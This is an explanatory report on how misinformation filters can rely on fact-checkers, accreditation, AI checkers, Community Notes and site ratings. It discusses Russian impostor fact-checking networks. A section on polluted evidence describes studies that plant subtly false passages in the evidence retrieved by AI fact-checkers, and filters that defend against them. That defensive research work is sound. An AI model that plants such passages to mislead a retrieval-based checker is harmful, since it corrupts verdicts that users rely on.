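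The International Fact-Checking Network's *Complaints Policy* says that the network "is not an appeals body". It considers whether an organisation has broken its code of principles, and can respond with a private discussion, a public statement, a suspension or, for very serious violations, the loss of accreditation. For example, in 2019 it investigated a complaint about Science Feedback's fact-check of Lila Rose, the founder of an American anti-abortion group. An independent assessor found the fact-check's conclusions fair and accurate, Poynter reported. The network still found that Science Feedback had fallen short of its standards by not telling readers about positions held by two people who had reviewed the evidence, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

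Courts are another way to correct fact-checkers, but they can also silence them. In 2021 a Brazilian judge ordered the fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos to remove references to the magazine Revista Oeste, which had complained of financial damage. Poynter (2022) described this as censorship.

Fact-checkers also revise their own work. In May 2021 PolitiFact removed a September 2020 fact-check from its database pending a review. The fact-check had relied on researchers who said the COVID-19 virus could not have been manipulated, and PolitiFact said in a notice, quoted in Friedman's *Checking the Fact Checkers*, that scientists now disputed this more widely. A filter that uses a downloaded copy of the database would keep applying the old verdict until its developer updated the copy.

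People who object to a label may be disputing the fact-checker's verdict or the software's decision to match it to their post. Complaints about the verdict should go to the fact-checker, who alone can change it. But if software has attached a sound fact-check to a post that never made the claim, the fact-checker is not at fault and may not know about the post, so the platform needs its own staff to handle complaints about matches. It should also show users which fact-check led to the label so that they know what they are disputing.

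## Which fact-checkers should a filter rely on?

Developers don't have measured accuracy rates for each fact-checker, so they have to choose a filter's sources using indirect evidence. Fame is a poor guide because it favours large newsrooms that publish in English, and an impostor can copy a famous name. Accreditation is better evidence because an outsider has examined how the organisation works.

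### What accreditation tests

The IFCN accredits fact-checkers worldwide. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) accredits those that focus on a Council of Europe country, Kosovo, Belarus or Russia. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* and EFCSN's *Code of Standards* contain similar rules.

| | IFCN | EFCSN |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | More than one named source for each key element of a claim, unless only one exists | At least two sources for the central claim, unless only one exists |
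| Public disclosure of funding | Each source that supplies 5% or more of revenue | Main sources, including those above 5%, plus all income from online platforms and public funders |
| Corrections | A published policy, and corrections that readers of the original are likely to see | The same, plus a public record of past corrections |
| Who decides | Independent assessors apply 31 criteria, and an advisory board reviews their work | Two external assessors, who don't know each other's identity, advise a governing body that needs a two-thirds majority |
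| Renewal | Every two years after five successful renewals, and more often before that | Every two years |

Both codes require fact-checkers to explain their methods and to apply the same standards whoever made the claim. The IFCN won't accredit an organisation if a state, a party or a politician controls its editorial work. State funding doesn't disqualify an organisation if the assessor finds a clear separation between the funding and the editorial work.

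IFCN assessors work through the criteria one at a time. In a 2018 assessment, the Irish news site The Journal gave its company number and its membership of Ireland's Press Council as proof of registration, and the assessor, Margot Susca, marked that criterion "fully compliant". In 2024 the network reviewed 226 applications, 61 of them from newcomers, and certified 116 organisations, according to Poynter's *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds*. Those figures don't give a rejection rate, because some of the other applications may still have been under review.

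None of this shows that individual verdicts are right. A fact-checker can quote two named experts, link to every source, disclose every funder and still be wrong because both experts were. An early IFCN page, *International Fact-Checking Network fact-checkers' code of principles*, listed the organisations that had passed, with the caveat that "no further endorsement of their work should be presumed". The EFCSN won't examine a complaint about a single article unless it involves a significant breach of the code. It also admits that its assessors lack the power to verify members' declarations about their ownership and finances, so it can only open a sanctions procedure if a false declaration comes to light.

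Accreditation rules still make errors easier to find and fix, since a reader who doubts a verdict can follow the links and repeat the work. That is a good reason to prefer an accredited source to an unknown one, but it doesn't justify giving the source a score such as "95% reliable".

The accreditors have conflicts of interest too. Fact-checkers drafted the European code, and the EFCSN requires members of its governing body to step aside when their own organisations are being discussed. Poynter houses both the IFCN and PolitiFact. The IFCN also supports many of the organisations it judges, and a fund it runs has awarded nearly $6 million to 134 fact-checkers since 2023. Outside assessors reduce the problem but don't remove it.

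A reader who commented on Poynter's article also fairly criticized the IFCN for demanding transparency from its members while keeping no public record of the complaints it receives. Poynter says the complaints system screens out frivolous submissions and protects fact-checkers from coordinated harassment. That explains why the network filters complaints, but not why it couldn't publish a summary of the serious ones. The EFCSN reports the outcome of its compliance cases every year.

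Relying only on accredited sources also reduces coverage. The IFCN had 182 accredited organisations after its 2024 reviews. Even if all of them are among the 437 active projects in Ryan's census, a filter that accepted only IFCN members would leave out more than half of the world's projects. Some of those projects may be careless or partisan, but others may be the only ones checking claims in their language.

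### Who pays

Fact-checkers often disclose funding from a technology company. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, Meta's programme supplied on average 34.3% of organisations' revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% the year before. Grants supplied 46.2%. The Meta figure is probably somewhat higher than the true average across all the organisations, because the published averages for the eleven sources of income total 128%, even though each organisation's answers had to total 100%. Perhaps the network left blank answers out of each average.

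The survey's figures on financial dependence don't have this problem. They show that 56.9% of organisations got at least half their income from a single source, and 34.3% got at least three-quarters from one. Of the 85 organisations that answered a question about their income from Meta, 37.7% got more than half their income from the company.

A funder can influence which claims a fact-checker checks more easily than it can influence the verdicts. The IFCN's code forbids funders from influencing verdicts, though the studies of agreement between fact-checkers did not test whether they do. Because Meta's programme excludes politicians' speech, a newsroom that depends on Meta's funding has less reason to investigate a minister's misleading statistic than a viral hoax. Its work will suit a filter for Facebook posts better than one for a chatbot that people ask about politics.

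Fact-checkers can also lose their funders. In 2025, 18.2% of the surveyed organisations lost a partnership or funding agreement with a technology platform. In Australia, Google decided to stop funding AAP FactCheck, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). If Meta closed its programme everywhere, about 32 of the surveyed organisations would lose more than half their income at once. Every filter that used their verdicts would get fewer new entries, including filters run by companies that had never paid for fact-checks.

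### Political pressure

Governments can affect a database too. In the same survey, 29.2% of organisations said that authorities had pressured, restricted or interfered with them in 2025, and 20.4% faced legal action over their journalism, up from 16.4% in 2024. Harassment was more common, although it fell from 78% to 65%. Cases that year included a raid on CRTA, a Serbian civil-society group, and proposed legislation in Hungary. The IFCN condemned the raid in a statement listed by Poynter, and declared its support for the fact-checker Lakmusz in response to the legislation.

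This kind of pressure probably causes missing verdicts more often than false ones. A newsroom that fears prosecution may leave a minister's claim alone, and the database doesn't record which claims went unchecked out of fear. It can therefore have few entries about a country's government even when that country has several honest, accredited fact-checkers.

### The charges of bias and censorship

Many critics think fact-checkers abuse their power. Mark Zuckerberg justified ending Meta's American fact-checking programme by saying that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had "destroyed more trust than they've created", in remarks quoted by UTS. Elon Musk, who owns X, argues that a crowd of users will correct false information without ideological bias.

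Fact-checkers reject the charges of censorship and bias. In 2024, 130 organisations supported a statement that read, "Censorship removes information. Fact-checking adds it" (Poynter, 2024). Angie Drobnic Holan, who directs the IFCN, told the field's annual conference in June 2026 that critics had accused fact-checkers of bias "even when we made every effort to be fair and nonpartisan". She attributed the attacks to political players who wanted to avoid accountability for false messages, according to *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026).

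As with "missing context" labels, the reply about censorship applies to publishing a fact-check, but not to demoting or blocking a post because of it. Holan's reply about bias is sincere but does little to settle the question, because people who try hard to be fair can still share a blind spot. The existing studies can't settle it either, as the previous section explained.

The network's own language can make the charge of bias harder to answer. In an April 2025 newsletter, the IFCN argued that Trump and his supporters want lies to spread without contradiction, and called this "the real infringement on freedom of speech". The IFCN's code allows members to advocate accuracy in public debate, and the newsletter could count as such advocacy. But it gives a Republican reader some reason to wonder whether the IFCN would notice bias against Republicans in the fact-checkers it accredits.

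In October 2026 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, advised fact-checkers who cover elections to expect political actors and bad-faith critics to call them censors. This is sensible advice, as long as fact-checkers don't assume that everyone who complains is acting in bad faith; the BMJ, for example, had a real grievance. Even unfair distrust matters to a filter's developer, because people who reject a fact-checker may also reject the filter's labels.

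### Impostors

Anyone with a website can add ClaimReview markup to a page. To appear in Google's special search display, publishers needed a corrections policy and traceable sources, and sites belonging to parties or politicians were not eligible. But according to Google's guide, an algorithm decided which pages qualified. People can also write the markup through Google's API if they show that they control the site, but that doesn't establish whether the site's fact-checks are honest.

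States have used fake fact-checks as propaganda. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, an outlet called War on Fakes published articles that looked like fact-checks and supported Russia's account of the war. It compared footage of a wounded child in Mariupol to supposedly staged videos from Syria. DFRLab's *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal* (2022) traces smaller attempts back to 2017 and argues that such outlets exploit the moral authority people give to apolitical fact-checkers. *Facing the Truth*, from Cardiff University, calls the tactic "mimicry and legitimation" because it copies the language, format and processes of real fact-checking.

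Russia has since built a network, the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN). Its promoters announced it at a Moscow forum on 20 November 2024, according to EDMO's *Putin's new plan to undermine fact-checking*, and the Russian foreign ministry presented it the following April. Its name differs from the IFCN's by one word, which Euronews (2025) considers unlikely to be a coincidence. Maria Zakharova, the ministry's spokeswoman, described the network as an answer to Western disinformation and to "biased pseudo-fact-checking".

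TASS, Russia's state news agency, and ANO Dialog, a non-profit that Moscow's city government set up, founded the Russian fact-checking platform. The European Union had put sanctions on ANO Dialog in 2023 for spreading disinformation and running War on Fakes, according to DW's *Is Russia's new fact-checking platform credible?* (2025).

Those connections are a good reason for suspicion, but the articles provide stronger evidence. One, about Romania's elections, claimed that a 2024 Eurobarometer survey had found that only 22% of Romanians supported aid to refugees and only 13% favoured Ukraine's status as a candidate for EU membership. DW checked the survey and found that support was significantly higher in both cases. Another article blamed the Soros family for organising protests against Trump because two of the many groups involved had received grants from the family's foundation. Maiquel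 Rosauro, writing for the Brazilian fact-checker Lupa, describes a GFCN check that set out to refute the claim that an explosion had been an attack, although the tabloid article it was checking had never said so.

A developer could repeat DW's test on any publisher by picking several articles and checking their numbers against the sources they cite. The developer wouldn't need to know who founded the publisher or what its politics are.

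State funding alone is a poor reason to exclude a source. DW is a government-funded German broadcaster, and many public broadcasters do good fact-checking. Editorial control matters more, and the IFCN's rule reflects this. Holan told DW that journalists "must be free to publish findings that contradict the government". So a developer can ask a state-funded applicant for fact-checks that contradict its own government, and should worry if there are none.

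In November 2026 Google suspended the GFCN's account, which cut off its access to YouTube. According to Mironov's *Международные фактчекеры объявили, что Google незаконно заблокировал их аккаунт* (2026), a report for the Russian state outlet Vesti, the network said Google had cited export restrictions and sanctions. The Russian embassy in Washington called the suspension politically motivated "arbitrary censorship" and said the network was on no sanctions list, according to El Destape's *Rusia denunció que Google dio de baja una cuenta de chequeo* (2026). That could be true even if a founder is under sanctions. A suspension based on sanctions would not be a finding about accuracy, and losing a Google account doesn't remove ClaimReview markup from a website, so developers of filters still have to exclude such a source themselves.

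The Duke Reporters' Lab offers a model for choosing fact-checkers without relying entirely on accreditation. *How We Identify Fact-Checkers* (Adair and Stencel, 2016) explains that the Lab considers many attributes before adding a project to its database. According to Wikipedia's *List of fact-checking websites*, the Lab looks at whether a project examines all sides, reaches conclusions about specific claims, reveals its sources, methods and funding, and has news and information as its main mission. It also considers whether the project tracks political promises, which seems less relevant to a filter. A network that a foreign ministry launched to counter its opponents would have trouble showing that it examines all sides.

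### When two fact-checkers agree

Once a filter has several admitted sources, it can sometimes combine their verdicts. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a fact-checker gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the claim is false after a verdict of "false":

odds after = odds before × P("false" | claim is false) / P("false" | claim is true)

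The starting odds are even, or 1 to 1, and the fraction is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds become 9 to 1, a 90% chance that the claim is false. If a second fact-checker with the same accuracy investigates independently and also says "false", the odds rise ninefold again to 81 to 1, a chance of about 98.8%.

But if the second fact-checker simply copied the first, its verdict adds nothing and the figure stays at 90%. Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose the second copies the first in a share *d* of cases and otherwise works independently. After two verdicts of "false", the odds are:

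9 × (0.9 + 0.1*d*) / (0.1 + 0.9*d*)

The fraction divides the chance that the second fact-checker repeats a correct "false" verdict by the chance that it repeats a mistaken one.

| How often the second copies the first | Chance that the claim is false when both say so |
|---|---|
| Never | 98.8% |
| 10% of the time | 97.7% |
| 25% | 96.2% |
| 50% | 94.0% |
| Always | 90.0% |

A fact-checker that copies another half the time provides less than half the benefit of an independent second opinion. Fact-checkers can also repeat each other's errors without copying. If two of them ask the same expert and the expert is wrong, both will probably be wrong. In the IFCN's survey, 81% of organisations collaborated with other fact-checkers and 77.4% used AI tools for research. Both practices may well improve each fact-check, but they also make it more likely that several organisations will make the same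 mistake.

Impostors can exploit a filter that ignores connections between fact-checkers. ANO Dialog ran War on Fakes and co-founded the GFCN, and Rosauro found that Lapsha Media, a GFCN member that calls itself a fact-checking agency, is also an ANO Dialog project. If a filter treated the three as independent and each 90% accurate, it would calculate a 99.9% chance that a verdict they agreed on was correct. It should count them as one source, and DW's findings are reason to rate that source's accuracy below 90%.

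The same arithmetic applies when fact-checkers disagree. A verdict from a fact-checker who is right 70% of the time changes the odds by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Suppose one fact-checker with 90% accuracy calls a claim false and two with 70% accuracy independently call it true. The odds that the claim is false are 9 / (2.33 × 2.33), or about 1.7 to 1. That is a 62% probability that the claim is false, although a filter using a majority vote would treat it as true.

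These calculations need accuracy figures that nobody has, and a single overall percentage wouldn't be enough. If 80% of the claims in a database are false, a publisher that labels every claim "false" will be right 80% of the time. But both probabilities in the fraction would be 1, because the publisher gives the same verdict to true and false claims, so its verdicts would never change the odds. Combining verdicts can't make up for choosing publishers carelessly, since only a few per cent of checked claims have a second verdict.

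### Rules for choosing and keeping sources

A sensible default is to accept organisations on the current IFCN and EFCSN lists. The developer should check the lists rather than rely on badges, because the IFCN warns that an organisation can display its badge without being a member. The filter should also identify publishers by web domain rather than by the author's name in ClaimReview, because the publisher types that name itself, while Google requires the fact-check's address to be on the same domain as the page with the markup.

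For languages and countries with no accredited fact-checker, someone has to review candidate sources by hand, using criteria like the Duke Lab's and a few spot checks like DW's. The filter could show a new source's fact-checks to human moderators as suggestions, without acting on them automatically, until the source has built up a record. This keeps some of the coverage that a strict rule would lose, with much less risk than acting on the fact-checks automatically.

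The weight a filter gives each fact-checker should depend on the subject and the language. A medical fact-checking team may be excellent on vaccines and no better than anyone else on tax policy. The EFCSN partly recognises this by requiring a meaningful connection with the country where the misinformation comes from, and by normally assessing multilingual organisations in at least two languages. Without measured accuracy for each topic, precise weights would be guesses, so it is better to use a simple order of preference, starting with fact-checkers who know the country and cite primary evidence on the particular claim.

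The filter should compare the evidence behind two verdicts before counting them as separate support. The developer can store each fact-check's links, the experts it quotes and the publisher's owner. If two fact-checks depend on the same expert or one cites the other, they should count as one verdict. Software will miss some of these connections, so the developer would be wise to treat agreement as weaker evidence than the 98.8% figure suggests.

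Users need to see where a verdict came from, so a label should name the fact-checker, give the date, quote the verdict and link to the article. A user who distrusts PolitiFact can then read its evidence or discount its verdict, which isn't possible with a label that reads only "independent fact-checkers". Accredited organisations must publish a way to request corrections, and the label could link to that as well.

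An audit can find bad sources, but ranking good ones takes far more work. Suppose a reviewer rechecks 20 random verdicts from each publisher and investigates any publisher with five or more errors. This test would flag 99% of publishers whose verdicts are wrong half the time, but only 4% of those with a 10% error rate. Telling a 10% error rate from a 15% one would take several hundred verdicts from each publisher. An impostor could also pass a random audit by publishing many accurate checks of harmless rumours and false ones only about the war in Ukraine. The reviewer should therefore take extra samples from topics in which the publisher, its owner or its main funder has a stake.

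Whether a filter removes a source should depend on why the source lost its membership. The EFCSN can suspend a member for between three months and three years, or expel it. A serious sanction is a reason to stop acting on the publisher's verdicts, including old ones, until somebody has reviewed them. The platform can then use the filter's record of past flags to reconsider labels that relied solely on that publisher. But membership can also lapse because a small newsroom ran out of money and never applied for renewal. That doesn't make its old fact-checks less accurate, so the filter should keep them.

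## Can AI checkers, crowd notes or source ratings fill the gaps?

Even a filter with well-chosen sources can't match a claim that fact-checkers haven't checked. Some alternatives don't need an existing fact-check. An AI system can search for evidence, a platform's users can write corrections, or a filter can judge a story by the website that published it.

### How an AI checker investigates a claim

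Putta, Devasier and Li (2025), in *ClaimCheck*, describe a checker built from small, freely available language models. It begins much like a database filter, by searching Google for the claim and keeping results from 17 sites, such as Snopes, Africa Check and Reuters. A language model reads these articles in turn, and if one deals with the claim, the system bases its verdict on that article. Otherwise it treats the claim as new and goes through these steps:

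1. It rewrites the claim to include who made it and when.
2. It writes questions whose answers would settle the claim.
3. It turns each question into a short search query and fetches the top five web pages.
4. It reads the pages in order until one answers the question, and saves any others that are highly relevant to the claim.
5. It discards answers and pages that turn out to be irrelevant.
6. It gives a verdict with a written explanation. The options are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking".

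In one test claim, taken from a speech, the speaker said Donald Trump had called climate change a hoax, suggested detonating a nuclear bomb over the Atlantic to deal with hurricanes, and blamed a lack of airports for problems in the Revolutionary War. The system wrote a separate question for each accusation. A database filter would have needed an entry for each one, or a fact-check of the whole passage.

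ClaimCheck gave the right verdict on 62.6% of 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checkers had examined. Without its first step, a search for existing fact-checks, it scored 59.8%. The step added little partly because the test allowed only fact-checks older than the claim. Two other systems scored 75.2% and 72.4%, but their search was easier because they used a prepared collection of about 1,000 pieces of evidence per claim.

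Judging the evidence was also difficult. GPT-4o scored lower when it gave the final verdict using ClaimCheck's evidence (39.6%) than when it had no evidence (53.2%). The small model that normally gives the verdict scored 28.0% before training on AVeriTeC examples and 62.6% afterwards. The training probably taught it how AVeriTeC's labels distinguish "refuted" from "not enough evidence", which would help less with claims from elsewhere.

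### Accuracy on recent claims

Newer models with web search get higher scores. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could label claims as true or false, using claims in five languages drawn from Community Notes that X displayed in 2025. The three models that could search the web reached macro F1 scores of 76%, 78% and 84%, while no model without web search scored above 72%. Results varied by language and subject. On claims about finance, the weakest of the three models with web search scored 84% in Japanese and 59% in French.

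The labels in this test come from the notes, and the researchers agreed with 90.3% of the labels in a sample they checked. A perfect checker would therefore score only about 90%, which makes 84% look very good. But the claims were probably easier to check than average. Each came from a post with a note that people of differing views had found helpful, so somebody had already found convincing evidence.

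The models also searched the web months after people had made the claims. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) measured how much later evidence helps by dating the web pages supplied with AVeriTeC claims and comparing a model's accuracy with and without the later ones. The model scored 84.4% with all the evidence and 78.2% with only the pages known to predate the claim. They attribute about half of the difference to hindsight and the rest to the removal of pages, which left many claims with little or no evidence. On a second dataset, where only 4% of the evidence was newer than the claim, the difference was negligible.

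During the first hours of a rumour, when most people see it, a live filter doesn't have the evidence that emerges later. Developers can try to recreate those conditions by restricting a search to older pages, but date filters let some newer pages through. An illustration in the ClaimCheck paper shows the system reading a US government press release about Lee Zeldin, who took over the Environmental Protection Agency in 2025, although the AVeriTeC dataset dates from 2023.

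Models can also judge a claim using memorised information about how the story turned out. Lu and Setiawan asked a model to judge claims without any evidence, first as written and then with the names hidden. For example, "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became a sentence about an unnamed place and an unnamed person. The share of true claims that the model recognised fell from 42% to 13%. This suggests that its verdicts had relied on memorised information, although hiding names also makes a claim harder for anyone to judge.

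One solution is to test models on claims newer than their training data. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built such a test, ClaimReview2025Q4, from 901 English claims that IFCN-accredited organisations checked in the last three months of 2025. They first had six models write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared its evidence with that in the published fact-check. For 17% to 29% of the claims, depending on the model, the fact-check written from memory already contained much of the published evidence.

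A model can reject some new claims using facts it already knows. One claim from November 2025 was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. No model had seen the claim before, but senators must be at least 30 and Trump was born in 2006, so he would be too young. Another was that British people over 60 can get a free television licence for life, which a model can reject if it knows the rules in force since 2020.

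He and colleagues then used the AI fact-checking system DEFAME to let the models search the web, and compared the models' scores on the two groups of claims. The table shows macro F1 for five of the six models, averaged over the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence".

| Model | Claims it could largely answer from memory | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.7% | 52.8% |
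| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 61.2% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.5% | 47.2% |

The drops for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are small enough to be chance. On the 154 claims that none of the six models could answer from memory, every model had a macro F1 below 56%. Their accuracy ranged from 49% to 64%, whereas a program that always answered "refuted" would have been right 68% of the time. Such a program would be useless, with a macro F1 of only 27%, but the comparison shows how unreliable the models' verdicts were on new events. Newer models probably do better.

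An AI checker in a live filter can legitimately answer from memory. If a fifth of new claims rest on old facts, it can check many of them on the day they appear, before any fact-checker has published a verdict. The score for all claims is therefore a fair guide to the checker's average performance on a similar mix of claims, but the lower score is a better guide to its performance on breaking news.

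### The case that AI-first checking has arrived

Benchmarks may also lag behind the AI checkers a skilled person can build. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, describes running a new AI agent overnight on 82 photos from X. He calls the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do".

One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The agent found an interview suggesting that they met around 2009. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf and found that the publisher had announced that version for June 2005. Few human fact-checkers would have thought to look up the Xbox release date. In another case, the agent traced a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress to a 2023 photograph of him on a film set, wearing a T-shirt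 and a miniskirt.

Many of the other checks relied on older fact-checking work, because a "new" photo turned out to be a variation on an old one or the same picture someone had debunked ten years earlier. Caulfield considers this normal, since fact-checkers also spend much of their time finding and reusing earlier explanations. But it means the agent's results partly depend on how well fact-checkers have documented old hoaxes. If they published less, the agent would have to work out more cases from scratch.

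Caulfield gives no error rate and says the agent's work needs human validation. Caulfield also chose the article's examples, so they are good evidence that an AI system can do excellent research but don't show how often it is confidently wrong. Caulfield expects every fact-checker to be supervising a largely automated process by mid-2027. That could greatly increase the number of fact-checks, and so improve database filters, as long as people have time to review the drafts.

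The same technology is harder to use as an automatic filter, because no person reviews its verdicts before they take effect. It would also be expensive to run on every post. Singh and colleagues mention that web-search services can charge tens of dollars per thousand sources, and the most accurate model in their test cited about 22 sources per claim. At $20 per thousand, that is 44 cents a claim, or $440,000 for a million posts with one claim each. As with false matches, wrong flags could easily outnumber correct ones, because most posts aren't false. A platform would do better to reserve such a checker for posts that are spreading quickly or that users have questioned.

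### When the evidence is polluted

An AI checker relies on the pages it reads, some of which are wrong or deliberately deceptive, and bad evidence can make a model less accurate than it would be with no evidence. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *MIRAGE*, using long answers to general questions. GPT-4o-mini had an average factual accuracy score of 76% when it answered from memory. The score fell to 54% when half the passages it received contained subtle errors, and to 40% when all of them did.

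Their defence breaks the retrieved passages into statements. A second model judges which ones support or contradict statements from other sources, and the system drops those that conflict with the rest. If too many contradictions remain, or the surviving statements come from too few websites, the system ignores the search results and answers from what the model learned in training. This raised the score to 83% when half the passages were bad and 78% when all were.

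That is an impressive recovery, but the method will be less useful for breaking news, because a model's training data doesn't include what happened this morning. Counting agreement also fails when many websites repeat the same falsehood, just as a filter errs when it counts several outlets with one owner as independent fact-checkers.

*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) tests a filter designed for fact-checking systems. The filter discards retrieved passages that fit poorly with the others in meaning and vocabulary. It caught 70–86% of the misleading passages the researchers planted, and on one of two datasets it recovered 73–80% of the accuracy lost to them. An earlier defence, with a reported detection rate of 94%, caught only 27–38% of these passages because they were more fluent than those it was designed for. The researchers planted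 passages only in the evidence used to train the system, so their results don't show how well the new filter would protect a live search.

### Notes that need agreement across viewpoints

Users write and rate Community Notes. X's algorithm looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, because a simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. Meta built its own system on X's public code, according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* by the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its decisions about content.

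In simplified form, the algorithm treats each rating as a sum:

rating ≈ baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

It estimates all these numbers from the ratings people give notes. Suppose there are two camps of equally generous raters, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and the baseline is 0.5. If everyone in the first camp rates a note 1 and everyone in the second rates it 0, a slant of 0.5 explains all the ratings and the note's helpfulness is 0. If both camps rate a second note 1, slant can't explain the ratings, so the second note's helpfulness is 0.5. The platform displays a note only if its helpfulness is above a threshold.

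The algorithm divides contributors along whatever line best explains their ratings, which may not be political. An expert told the Oversight Board that in some countries the line might be whether contributors like a particular football star. The algorithm would then look for agreement between the player's fans and critics instead of between political opponents. Even when it finds the right divide, a single scale can't represent a society split by religion, language and caste at once. The Board warns that members of a majority could then agree on a misleading note about a minority.

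Requiring agreement keeps out many partisan notes, but it also lets either camp block an accurate one, so notes are least likely to appear on divisive claims, such as those about elections. The Board cites a study of misleading posts on X for which somebody had proposed an accurate note. Users never saw the note on 74% of those posts. Another study found that only 8.3% of the notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025 were published, after an average of 26 hours. On Meta's platforms the share was 6% in 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*.

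In other ways, notes can cover more than professional fact-checks. Meta's *Community Notes* page confirms that contributors can write notes about politicians' posts, which its fact-checkers could not rate. Notes can also add context to opinions and to accurate but misleading posts. Meta doesn't show a post to fewer people because it has a note, so a mistaken note harms the author less than a mistaken "False" rating would.

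### Do notes cover the claims that fact-checkers check?

In September 2026 Indicator looked at Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of them had a note, compared with 20.5% for posts on X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines, the health benefits of nicotine pouches, and fraud in New York's mayoral election.

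Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and needs time, and that on a given day notes appear on twice as many posts as the American fact-checking programme labelled. Meta's figure and the AFP comparison can both be true if contributors mostly write about other things. The comparison measures overlap, so it would miss any useful notes on posts that AFP never examined. But the posts it covered were ones that professionals had considered worth checking, and even on X about four in five had no note. Angie Drobnic Holan of the IFCN told Indicator that notes may give the appearance of correcting falsehoods while the most important claims, especially polarising ones, get no note.

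Meta's totals are hard to interpret. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that 1.4 million contributors had produced just over 50,000 notes in about a year and a half, or roughly 100 a day. In 2025, Meta put fact-checking labels on more than 49 million pieces of content in the EU. Stephan Mündges, who has coordinated the EFCSN, attributes the gap to how copies are handled. Software applies a fact-check to duplicates at once, while each copy of a post needs its own note.

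That explanation is partly out of date. According to Meta's page, a note can now spread to identical or nearly identical posts in the same app if enough contributors agree that it should. The two totals also count different things, since one fact-check can label thousands of posts. Still, waiting for contributors to agree takes longer than automatic matching, and Meta hasn't published how many posts carry notes, which is the figure needed for a proper comparison.

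### Meta's test in Latin America

On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing crowd notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, from Mexico to Argentina. People there can sign up to contribute, but the public won't see the notes during the test, and fact-checking continues. Once Meta is confident that the system works well, it plans to publish notes and move away from fact-checking in those countries. It has given no timetable, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026), and Mündges points out that it hasn't said what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

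The Oversight Board had advised Meta in March to leave countries with repressive governments, organised disinformation networks or continuing conflicts out of Community Notes, at least at first. Contributors in such places may be afraid to take part, and a government could use many accounts to get its own notes approved. In the Board's *Statement on Meta’s Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026), its co-chairs say some of the 16 countries have these problems. They don't say which, but the 16 include Nicaragua and Venezuela, whose governments have jailed journalists. They also say Meta hasn't yet sent the report they requested on how it will choose countries, and urge it not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking.

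LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 Latin American fact-checkers, makes the same request. Fourteen organisations in the region take part in Meta's programme, so the network's members have money at stake. But they also reasonably ask which reliable sources note writers will cite if fact-checkers lose their funding.

### Where notes get their evidence

Whether crowd notes can fill the gaps depends on how often they use fact-checks now. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify the sources that notes on X cited. They found that about 5% of English-language notes linked to a professional fact-check, up to five times the share in earlier research. Among notes rated helpful, the share was about 7%. Notes about broader misinformation narratives, such as conspiracy theories, were about twice as likely to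 cite a fact-check.

Most notes don't cite fact-checkers directly. In Singh and colleagues' English data, common sources included government sites, Reuters, company websites and Wikipedia. A contributor correcting a politician's misquotation can link to the transcript. Conspiracy theories take more work to refute, and a volunteer can quickly cite evidence that a fact-checker may have spent days collecting. Losing fact-checkers would probably leave most notes unaffected but weaken those on the most persistent falsehoods. Notes may depend on fact-checkers somewhat more than their links show, since contributors can read a fact-check and cite its original sources instead.

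Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to an Indicator report cited by Mündges. AI contributors could ease the shortage of volunteers and shorten the wait for a first draft, but notes still have to wait for ratings, and each camp can still block accurate ones. AI-written notes are also a less independent check on AI verdicts, because a platform that compares an AI checker's answer with a published note may be comparing two AI systems that read the same web pages.

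### Ratings of whole websites

A website can be rated before it publishes a particular story. NewsGuard, for example, scores news sites out of 100 on criteria such as whether they correct errors and disclose who owns them. A filter can look up a linked site's score immediately, even when the story makes a new claim.

In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites, found that they were generally highly correlated, and combined them into one list of 11,520 websites. This means raters largely agree on which sites are better than others, but it doesn't establish how many of a site's stories are false.

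A site's score isn't enough to judge a single claim, because reliable sites make mistakes and unreliable ones publish many accurate stories. Suppose 95% of views go to reliable sites, where 1% of views are of false stories, and 5% go to unreliable sites, where 40% are. Out of 100,000 views, 950 would be of false stories on reliable sites and 2,000 of false stories on unreliable ones. Blocking the unreliable sites would remove about two-thirds of the views of false stories, but it would also remove 3,000 views of stories that weren't false and leave the 950 views of false stories on reliable sites.

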